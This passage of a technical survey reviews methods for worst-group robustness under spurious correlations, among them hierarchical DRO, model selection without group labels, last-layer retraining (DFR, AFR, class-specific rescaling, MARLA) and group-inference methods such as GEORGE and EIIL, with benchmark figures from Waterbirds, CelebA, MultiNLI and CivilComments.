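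Hierarchical DRO protects against small changes within each group as well as changes in the groups' shares. Let z(x) be the features of an input just before the last layer. The method replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that any nearby features would give:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g \, \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \; \max_{\|z' - z(x_i)\| \,\le\, \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z', y_i)$$

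The weights q are the group weights of ordinary group DRO, and setting ε to zero reduces the method to group DRO. The radius ε/√n_g is larger for smaller groups because their training examples represent the group less reliably. In the original CelebA, the radius for the 1,387 blond men is 7.2 times as large as for the 71,629 women who aren't blond. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that increases the loss, pulls them back if they leave the radius, and then updates the group weights and the model using the altered features.

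This recovered 12.3 of the 29.5 points on CelebA. Three other methods that use group labels scored between 50.3 and 60.6 percent there, no better than group DRO within the error. Jo and colleagues tested no label-free method under these shifts, so we can't calculate how much of the gap one would close. A method such as JTT would probably lose accuracy too, because upweighting repeats photos of blond men without glasses and cannot add any with glasses.

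Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, test training on data without group labels when the groups' shares and makeup change together. They also address two weaknesses of hierarchical DRO: a single step in the direction of higher loss may fall well short of the worst case, and the radius ε needs extensive tuning. For two-class problems, they use an exact reformulation of the worst case. If the last layer is linear with weight vector w, moving the features by at most ε can lower the correct class's score, relative to the other's, by at most ε‖w‖, so no search is necessary. They also learn a separate radius for each group from validation data.

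When most training examples lack group labels, Shen and colleagues use a second model to estimate the probability that each example belongs to each group. They train that model to improve the final classifier's performance on the worst validation group, even if its estimates of group membership are inaccurate. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy both with and without group labels in training. But the version for unlabeled data still needs a small set of labeled training examples, and it fits part of the model to validation data with group labels. It therefore relies more on group labels than JTT, which uses them only for model selection.

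## Choosing a model without group labels

Almost every label-free result so far comes from a model chosen using group labels in the validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO lost between 14 and 53 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, works better and needs only class labels. It avoids most of the loss when the main problem is a rare class, but it can miss poor accuracy on a group that makes up a small part of its class.

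### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned the three methods twice on each image dataset, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
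| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

LfF outperformed CVaR DRO when tuning used group labels but did far worse than it when tuning did not, so even the ranking of the methods depends on how researchers choose models.

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods fell below ERM's 72.6 percent on Waterbirds and 47.2 percent on CelebA. This comparison favors ERM, which was tuned with group labels. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained under standard settings is a closer match, and it reached 60.0 and 41.1 percent. JTT's 62.5 and 40.6 percent are nearly the same, so JTT seems to have had little or no advantage over ordinary training when it was tuned without group labels. The later rerun in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* also suggests this.

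Selecting models by average accuracy works against these methods because they give up some average accuracy to help small groups. JTT's best model on CelebA had an average accuracy of 88.0 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for ERM. A researcher looking for the highest average would reject that model and choose one that behaves more like ERM. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker ℓ2 penalties and longer training. Under those conditions, a network can fit all its training data, and reweighting has little effect.

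### How few labeled validation examples are enough

Labeling a validation set takes less work than labeling the training set, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a smaller validation set would be enough. They tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the usual validation data.

| Validation data used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
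| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption attributes the drop at 1/20 to CelebA, but the table shows it on Waterbirds. The main text agrees with the table, reporting that JTT still does well with 119 examples on Waterbirds (a tenth of the 1,199 validation images) and 993 on CelebA (a twentieth of 19,867).

A twentieth of the Waterbirds set is about 60 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, about 7 of these show a waterbird on land. Misclassifying one lowers accuracy on that group by 14 points, so the drop is unsurprising.

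The stable result on CelebA is more surprising, since 993 photos would include only 8 or 9 blond men if they were as common there as in the training set. If the true accuracy is 80 percent, an estimate from so few photos has a standard error of about 14 points. Either many of the candidate settings were good or the choice was lucky, and we can't tell which without error bars or repeated draws.

### How much each method loses

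Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison for all seven of their methods, using average validation accuracy to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping point. They report the mean drop in worst-group accuracy over the four standard datasets. The last column is the original result minus this drop.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Drop | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
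| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

The oracle loses nearly as much as ERM, so the gap between them grows only from 7.0 to 7.7 points. When every method is selected by average accuracy, class reweighting closes 68 percent of that gap, while JTT falls 3.5 points below ERM. The drops have no standard deviations, and the 68 percent figure is sensitive to small errors. But class reweighting's lead over JTT grows from 2.1 to 8.7 points, which suggests that JTT relies more on group labels for tuning.

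Group labels helped more in validation than in training. ERM with group-labeled validation data reached 73.5 percent, while group DRO with group labels only in training reached 65.6 percent. But anyone with group labels for the training set could set aside some of those examples for validation, so nobody needs to run group DRO without group labels for validation.

Group subsampling lost the least, probably because its results depend little on the hyperparameters, so a poor selection rule does less damage. Its five best hyperparameter combinations were within 3 points of each other on every dataset.

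### Worst-class accuracy as a stopping rule

Yang and colleagues compared many scores that need no group labels, beyond average accuracy, as rules for when to stop training. For each score, they picked the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the best validation result in a training run and measured its worst-group accuracy on the test set. The loss from using a score is how far this accuracy falls below the highest worst-group test accuracy of any checkpoint in the same run.

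| Dataset | Points lost with worst-class accuracy | Points lost with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| NICO++ | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Living17 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 0.9 |
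| Mean | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy had the smallest average loss of all the rules. CheXpert, MIMICNotes, CelebA and CivilComments account for 80 percent of its advantage over overall accuracy. All four have a rare class, and a model that performs poorly on this class can still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy therefore corrects for poor performance on the rare class, as class balancing does in training.

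Balanced accuracy, the mean of the class accuracies, was the next best rule, with an average loss of 3.4 points. Stopping at the highest AUROC led to a loss of 6.7 points. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the examples, so it doesn't reflect a badly placed cutoff, which was the main problem on MIMICNotes.

Another rule is to keep the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes an earlier label-free method that used this rule. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the rule lost 5.5 points on average and 27.2 on NICO++, which has 60 classes, probably because a model that is equally inaccurate on every class also has a small difference.

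### How the two tests differ

The average loss of 2.4 points is much smaller than the losses of 10.4 to 24.4 points that Idrissi and colleagues found, mostly because the only selection rule they tested was average accuracy. Another difference is that Yang and colleagues selected only a checkpoint within a training run whose hyperparameters were already fixed. Idrissi and colleagues also selected among 50 hyperparameter combinations, which leaves far more room for a bad choice.

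The two studies also used different datasets, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in their results. On the four datasets they share, stopping by overall accuracy lost an average of 10.8 points in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues and 16.5 points across the seven methods of Idrissi and colleagues.

Idrissi and colleagues found larger losses than Yang and colleagues, despite using a reference point that was easier to match. They measured losses relative to models they had chosen on validation data. Yang and colleagues measured losses relative to the checkpoint that did best on the test data, which nobody could identify in practice, so even selection by worst-group validation accuracy would show some loss. The choice of hyperparameters is therefore a more likely cause of the larger losses than the reference point.

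Yang and colleagues, citing Idrissi and colleagues, say that selecting models by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by over 20 percent. In Idrissi and colleagues' averaged results, only class subsampling had a drop that large.

### Why class accuracy can miss a small group

CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so men make up 5.7 percent of the blond class. With these proportions, accuracy on the class is

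$$A_{\text{blond}} = 0.943\,A_{\text{women}} + 0.057\,A_{\text{men}}$$

Suppose a model classifies 90 percent of the blond women and 40 percent of the blond men correctly, which gives it 87.1 percent accuracy on the blond class. A second model with the same accuracy on women but 80 percent accuracy on men doubles worst-group accuracy, yet its class accuracy is only 2.3 points higher, at 89.4 percent.

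The second model would still have the higher class accuracy if nothing else changed. But improving accuracy on one group often lowers it on another, and a loss of only 2.5 points on blond women would cancel the gain. A model with 87.5 percent accuracy on blond women and 80 percent on blond men has a class accuracy of 87.07 percent, below the first model's 87.14 percent. A researcher using worst-class accuracy would then keep the first model, which gets most blond men wrong.

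Worst-class accuracy is still a far better selection criterion than overall accuracy here. Blond men are only 0.85 percent of the photos, so doubling their accuracy from 40 to 80 percent would raise overall accuracy by only 0.34 points. The worst class also often contains the worst group. For the ERM model of Liu and colleagues, the group accuracies imply about 86.7 percent accuracy on blond faces and 97.1 percent on the others, so worst-class accuracy correctly identifies blond faces as the problem. A change that makes the model predict "blond" more readily will usually improve accuracy on both blond women and blond men. But the 86.7 percent average largely hides the model's 47.2 percent accuracy on blond men.

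The rule works much better on Waterbirds, where it lost only 0.8 points. Half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, so a 40-point gain on that group raises accuracy on the class by 20 points. In a validation set as skewed as the training data, where only 5 percent of waterbirds are on land, the same gain would add 2 points. Selecting by class accuracy on this balanced set requires no group labels, but it benefits from the group information used to build the set.

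This may also explain why average accuracy was such a poor guide for JTT on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues report an average that weights each group by its share of the training data. If they also tuned for that average, waterbirds on land counted for about 1 percent of the score, compared with about 11 percent in an unweighted average over the validation images.

### Choosing hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy

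Yang and colleagues also chose hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy. Each cell below gives worst-group test accuracy, first for models they chose by worst-group validation accuracy and then for those they chose by worst-class validation accuracy. None of the methods used group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 57.6 | 63.2 / 63.2 |
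| JTT | 71.0 / 71.2 | 66.0 / 48.3 | 64.3 / 51.0 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 / 75.5 | 62.2 / 60.2 | 68.7 / 62.9 |
| LfF | 74.7 / 75.0 | 53.0 / 53.0 | 50.3 / 42.2 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 / 70.0 | 82.2 / 74.1 | 68.2 / 61.0 |
| Class reweighting | 72.5 / 71.9 | 81.5 / 69.6 | 69.9 / 59.3 |
| Balanced softmax | 74.1 / 74.1 | 83.3 / 69.6 | 69.4 / 58.3 |

Choosing a model without group labels made almost no difference on Waterbirds, as expected from its balanced validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, JTT and the three class-balancing methods lost between 7 and 18 points, while ERM lost nothing. This is probably because class balancing already makes the two class accuracies similar, so the remaining differences in worst-class accuracy between candidate models are a poor guide to accuracy on small groups.

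Yang and colleagues emphasize that the average drop is less than 2 points, but that average hides these larger losses. It also appears to include ImageNetBG and Living17, where worst-group and worst-class selection are the same because these datasets have no attribute labels.

Across the four standard datasets, the oracle beats ERM by a total of 57.9 points when ERM's models are chosen by worst-class selection. Among fully label-free methods, class resampling closed 27 percent of this gap (15.6 points) and balanced softmax closed 16 percent. JTT did worse than ERM by 20.7 points, or −36 percent of the gap. With selection on test data, balanced softmax had closed 64 percent and JTT 25 percent. The shares under worst-class selection are somewhat pessimistic because the oracle's models were still selected on test data.

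JTT's figure also depends heavily on chance. In a separate test of network types, Yang and colleagues reran JTT on CivilComments with BERT and worst-class selection. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 51.0 in the main results. With the higher figure, JTT's share of the gap recovered on the four datasets would rise to −4 percent, which still means no recovery.

### Selection in methods from 2025 and 2026

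Many comparisons still use group labels to choose models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how well they would perform if no group labels were available.

Ye and colleagues present a method that needs no group annotations. It estimates a trained model's uncertainty about each example, then retrains the model's classifier on class-balanced data, weighting each example by its estimated uncertainty.

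*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, from 90.9 to 89.3 percent, when its method, POTER, did not use group labels. POTER reweights training examples using a reference set from the validation data. The standard version uses group labels both to build this set and to choose the model. The version without them used the whole validation set as its reference and chose the model by mean validation accuracy.

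According to the paper, this result requires validation data that is representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition by design, because its validation and test sets both split backgrounds evenly within each class. POTER benefits from this balance both when it reweights the training data and when the researchers choose a model. The result therefore gives little indication of how POTER would perform with a validation set drawn from the same skewed source as the training data.

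Collecting a small balanced set may be cheaper than labeling a large skewed one. The standard version of POTER still reached 89.8 percent worst-group accuracy with a reference set of about 60 examples. But those examples need accurate class labels. When the researchers made 30 percent of the reference labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9 to 82.5 percent.

Even with group labels, model selection remains a problem if the validation set contains too few minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem in a version of CelebA whose validation set had only two examples from the minority group. The researchers selected models by accuracy averaged over the groups, and the setting that scored best on the validation data did not do best on the test data.

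They warn that an extensive search can find a model that classifies both examples correctly by chance. A model that classifies half of the minority group correctly has a 25 percent chance of getting both right. Among ten such models with independent errors, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one gets both right.

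## Retraining only the last layer

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, balancing the last layer was enough to correct for spurious correlations and rare classes. If ordinary training already produces good features, a method can close the gap to group DRO by fitting only a new last layer, which is quick. The result depends on whether the features contain enough information about the class, and on whether the method can find good weights for them without group labels. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the features were good enough to match or nearly match group DRO. Finding the weights without group labels was harder, especially on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the features may not be good enough.

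### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognize birds. They trained a ResNet-50 on images made in the same way as Waterbirds, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. A network trained without minority examples scored 38.4 percent on the ordinary test images and 94 percent on the gray ones. A network trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 94.7 percent on the gray images. The ERM networks had therefore learned good features for birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

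Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), corrects those weights:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Freeze everything before the last layer, so that each input becomes a fixed list of features.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one, a logistic regression on the features, to held-out data in which every group is equally common.

DFR takes its held-out data from the validation set and subsamples them so that all groups are the same size. The smallest group in CelebA's validation set is blond men, with 182 photos, so DFR trains the new layer on 182 photos from each of the four groups, or 728 at a time. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer to ten such random subsets and average the weights. They also add an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, because there are few examples relative to the number of features. The penalty's strength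 is the only hyperparameter they tune.

Because DFR uses group labels to fit the last layer, though only on the validation set, it is better treated as a second reference point, with fewer labels than group DRO, than as a label-free rival. These are the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report, with group DRO's figures copied from earlier papers:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
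|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 55.6 ± 0.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR gained 82.7 of the 84.6 available points, or 98 percent. It clearly trailed group DRO only on MultiNLI.

### Balancing by class instead of group

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) retrains the last layer on half of the validation set, sampling each class equally often rather than balancing by group. It also fixes the hyperparameters in advance, so this version needs no group labels, even for tuning.

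On average over the four datasets, class-balanced retraining of the last layer reached 94 percent of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76 percent for retraining without class balancing. These percentages include the accuracy that ERM already had, so they are not shares of the gap closed. Plain ERM, with no retraining, also reaches 76 percent of DFR's worst-group accuracy.

The share of the gap closed requires the plain ERM results, which the paper lists separately from its main comparison:

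| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.4 | 44.1 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 61.9 |
| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| Retraining, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 | 77.9 |
| DFR | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 83.8 |
| Share closed, class-balanced | 110% | 64% | −44% | 100% | 73% |

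Class-balanced retraining closed 73 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO, compared with 5 percent for retraining without balancing. It closed 76 percent of the gap between ERM and DFR. The group DRO figures come from other papers, and the one for MultiNLI is about 4 points lower than those reported by Sagawa and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues.

The 73 percent is still an overestimate, because the retrained models learn from validation data that ERM didn't have. This matters most on Waterbirds, because its validation set is balanced. Adding the same data to ERM's training set raised its accuracy there from 72.4 to 81.6 percent.

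LaBonte and colleagues also ran a version that uses only the training set, holding out a small part of it to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4 percent on Waterbirds, 73.0 on CelebA, 63.0 on MultiNLI and 77.9 on CivilComments. This closed 50 percent of the gap overall but only 27 percent on Waterbirds. These results are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of four splits. Training the whole network with class balancing on the same data closed 21 percent of the gap.

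LaBonte and colleagues found that the last layer needs to be retrained on held-out data. When they retrained it on examples the network had already seen, accuracy on CivilComments was 61.9 percent, compared with 77.9 percent on held-out data. They leave the cause open, but one plausible reason is that the network has already memorized those examples.

To separate the effect of class balance from that of group balance, LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 CelebA photos per group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women, which kept the classes balanced. With about 2 blond men left, worst-group accuracy was 61.1 percent, 17 points above ERM. It rose to 78.2 percent with 23 blond men and 87.0 percent with 69. A similar change made almost no difference on CivilComments, where accuracy was 75.3 percent when the set kept a fortieth of the worst-group comments and 75.8 percent when it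 kept three quarters. Class balance accounts for most of DFR's gain on CivilComments but less than half of it on CelebA.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) adds a guess about which examples belong to minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80 percent of the training set and retrain the last layer on the other 20 percent. The network hasn't seen these examples, so it tends to do badly on the ones that break the spurious correlation. Each example i gets the weight

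$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where p̂ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class, β is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly AFR emphasizes poor predictions. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with p̂ = 0.9. AFR computes the weights once, then minimizes the weighted loss plus a penalty for moving the last layer away from its ERM values.

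Qiu and colleagues tuned γ, the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so AFR, like JTT, relies on group labels for tuning, though it may need very few. On Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best result with about five labeled validation images, while DFR did worse than ERM when it fit the last layer to so few.

With the full validation set, AFR reached 90.4 percent on Waterbirds, 82.0 on CelebA, 73.4 on MultiNLI and 68.7 on CivilComments. It closed 84 percent of the gap between the ERM and group DRO results in *Just Train Twice*, compared with 78 percent for JTT. Replacing that 2021 ERM baseline with the better-tuned one from Idrissi and colleagues lowers AFR's share to 60 percent and JTT's to 46. These comparisons combine results from different studies, so they are only a rough guide.

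Part of the gain comes from the class weights β. With γ = 0, the weights no longer depend on the errors, and AFR is just class-balanced retraining. Qiu and colleagues found that this setting improved significantly on ERM on Waterbirds, which they attribute to the smallest group belonging to the rarer class. But the class weights do little to balance the groups. They raise waterbirds on land to only 2.5 percent of the total weight and, like class subsampling, give landbirds on water a smaller share than before. With γ = 4.4, every group had at least 15 percent of the total weight. The benefit of the class weights may also depend on training length, since accuracy with γ = 1, no penalty and a fixed 100 steps was 72.3 percent, no better than ERM.

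On CivilComments, the search over γ included 0, so the chosen model may have been plain class-balanced retraining. AFR's 5.5-point gain over ERM on MultiNLI is the clearest evidence that weighting by errors helps, because the classes there are equal in size and the gain can't come from the class weights.

On CelebA, the ERM model's errors don't distinguish the groups well enough. Blond men have the lowest accuracy under ERM, but blond women have the second lowest and are about 16 times as common, so most of the extra weight goes to them. Qiu and colleagues tried to train a small neural network to turn the ERM model's predictions and the class labels into balanced group weights, but failed. Retraining the last layer with weights based on the true groups reached as high as 86 percent, so the features were good enough, but AFR lacked information about the groups.

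### Rescaling the outputs

An even simpler correction changes none of the network's weights. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply the model's score for each class by a factor and predict the class with the highest result. With two classes, this is the same as moving the cutoff. If p is the predicted probability of blond hair and s is the factor for blond relative to not blond, the model predicts blond when sp > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + s). A factor of 9 lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1.

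A second version sorts the validation examples into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate factors for each cluster. Each test example gets the factors of its nearest cluster. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Original outputs | One set of factors | Factors per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 ± 6.1 | 82.8 ± 3.3 | 87.2 ± 2.0 |
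| Class reweighting | 70.6 ± 6.0 | 82.7 ± 5.2 | 84.8 ± 1.5 |
| JTT | 75.1 ± 3.6 | 82.9 ± 2.3 | 84.9 ± 4.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 89.7 ± 1.2 | 90.0 ± 2.3 |

The paper's table is easy to misread, because its first columns give "robust coverage" instead of accuracy. Robust coverage is the area under the curve that plots the best worst-group accuracy available at each level of average accuracy. In the row for rescaled ERM, the average accuracy of 95.8 percent and the worst-group accuracy of 82.8 percent come from different scaling factors, because Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each measure. Their trade-off curves show that raising worst-group accuracy lowers the average.

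Rescaling with one set of factors closed 90 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and using a separate set for each cluster closed 98 percent. With one set of factors, ERM, class reweighting and JTT gave nearly identical results, so their large differences on CelebA came mainly from where each method put the cutoff. Group DRO still led ERM by 6.9 points when both used one set of factors, close to the 7.2-point gap Idrissi and colleagues found after tuning ERM carefully.

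Rescaling still uses some group labels, because Seo and Han chose the factors by worst-group accuracy on group-labeled validation data. With 1 percent of CelebA's validation set, about 199 photos, rescaled ERM still averaged 79.2 percent, but with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The version with clusters fell to 60.4 percent because it has far more factors to choose.

A single cutoff helps less on Waterbirds than on CelebA. It raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.3 to 81.6 percent, which closes 45 percent of the gap to group DRO's 88.0. Predicting "waterbird" more readily improves accuracy on waterbirds on land but reduces it on landbirds on water, the other minority group. On CelebA, the two groups with the lowest accuracy are both blond, so one cutoff can help both. Separate factors for each cluster raised accuracy on Waterbirds to 89.3 percent, probably because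 the clusters partly separate the backgrounds.

On CivilComments, one set of factors closed 83 percent of a 13.2-point gap. On FMoW, a set of satellite images with 65 classes, group DRO scored slightly below ERM, so there was no gap to close.

### Later results without any group labels

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compares several last-layer methods without group labels and selects models by worst-class accuracy. Without those labels, DFR can only balance the classes.

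| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 41.7 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 75.8 |
| SELF | 77.4 | 43.6 | 20.9 | 36.9 | 45.0 |
| Evidential alignment | 78.9 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 74.5 |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 75.3 |

The DFR row follows the same pattern as class-balanced retraining in the 2023 experiments, with large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA and a loss on MultiNLI. The exception is CivilComments, where the gain was only 1.2 points. These results are probably not from an independent rerun, because the ERM, JTT and CVaR DRO results on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are identical to those of Yang and colleagues.

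Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), a second method from LaBonte and colleagues, finetunes the last layer on at most 500 held-out examples, those on which the ERM model and an early-stopped copy of it disagree most. With group labels for model selection, SELF had reached 83.9 percent on CelebA and 70.7 on MultiNLI. Without them, it fell far below ERM on both. Earlier results had suggested that the choice of examples was not the main reason for SELF's success, since randomly chosen examples gave 80.2 percent on CelebA with the same tuning, though with a standard deviation of 6.4. Evidential alignment, the 2025 method of Ye and colleagues, beat ERM on three of the five datasets but scored almost 15 points below it on CivilComments.

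AFR had mixed results on two sets of hospital records. On MIMIC-IV, it reached 74.2 percent, compared with 72.1 for ERM. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, it averaged 52.7 percent with a standard deviation of 14.4, while ERM reached 93.3. Selecting AFR's settings with group labels raised its average to 87.6 percent, still below ERM. Poor features probably didn't cause the gap, since ERM's last layer did well with features learned the same way. More likely, AFR put weight on the wrong examples and moved the last layer too far.

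MARLA, the method the 2026 paper proposes, limits how much the last layer can change. It weights examples by their errors, as AFR does, finds the few directions in which the features of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and corrects the ERM model's outputs using only those directions. When the whole last layer was allowed to change instead, accuracy fell from 90.1 to 82.0 percent on Waterbirds and from 75.3 to 56.4 percent on CheXpert.

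Measured against Yang and colleagues' group DRO results, MARLA closed 76 percent of the gap on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments combined, without group labels. That would be far better than any fully label-free result in their benchmark, but the baselines may not be comparable. On CivilComments, MARLA's average accuracy is 91.4 percent and ERM's is 85.4 percent, even though MARLA starts from an ERM model and ERM averages 92.3 percent elsewhere in the same paper. The 91.4 and 85.4 percent figures probably come from different training setups. MARLA's developers also ran the MARLA experiments themselves.

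### Where the frozen features fall short

Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the network never learned or has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for such cases using images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to learn but spurious, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the class. When the halves matched in all the training images, the network relied only on the top half, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing. It failed when the bottom half was a photo of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. When the halves matched in only 99 percent of the images, the network learned the car and truck features well enough for retraining to work.

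A standard ImageNet model classified 21.4 percent of images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised that share to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4 percent.

Of the four standard datasets, MultiNLI is the most likely to be one where ERM's features limit what retraining the last layer can achieve. Even with group labels for the held-out data, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of at most 74.7 percent in these experiments, about 3 points below the group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues. LaBonte and colleagues tested a variant of SELF that selects the examples ERM misclassifies most badly. The new last layer fit only 0.2 percent of the selected MultiNLI pairs, and they infer that learning these pairs would require different features. But this variant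 still had a worst-group accuracy of 72.2 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for their own DFR, so part of the shortfall relative to group DRO may come from how the last layer is fit.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Earlier layers may still contain this information, so they retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

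## Guessing the groups and then training on them

AFR fell short on CelebA because its ERM model's errors did not distinguish blond men from blond women well enough. An alternative is to have a reference model guess each example's group, then train a second model on the guesses as if they were true labels, using a method such as group DRO. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) describes this as the usual approach when group labels are scarce. JTT is a simple case that treats its error set as one guessed group and gives it a fixed weight instead of using group DRO.

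Papers on several of these methods report worst-group accuracy close to or above that of group DRO with known labels, but most of them copied the ERM and group DRO scores they compare against from earlier papers. In the newest method, the guessed groups made no measurable difference to the final result on Waterbirds.

### GEORGE and EIIL

GEORGE, a method from 2020, looks for groups in the features of a trained network. ERM features usually represent the background as well as the bird, so waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land may form separate clusters. As *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes it, the method has three steps:

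1. Train a model with ERM and compute the features of every training example.
2. Cluster the features to divide each class into guessed groups.
3. Run group DRO on the clusters, and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

No step uses a true group label. The same paper lists GEORGE's worst-group accuracy as 76.2 percent on Waterbirds and 53.7 percent on CelebA, compared with 63.3 and 40.3 percent for ERM and 90.7 and 89.3 percent for group DRO. GEORGE therefore closed 47 percent of the gap on Waterbirds and 27 percent on CelebA. Its clusters follow whatever varies most within a class, which may not be the spurious attribute. That may explain the weak result on CelebA, where faces with the same hair color also differ in age, pose and lighting.

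EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), from 2021, looks for the split of the training data that makes a trained model's behavior differ most between the two parts, which it calls environments. Let s_i be the score that the model gives to example i, and multiply all scores by a number α. Each example has a weight q_i(e) for its membership in environment e, and the weights of an example add up to one. EIIL keeps the model fixed and chooses the weights to maximize

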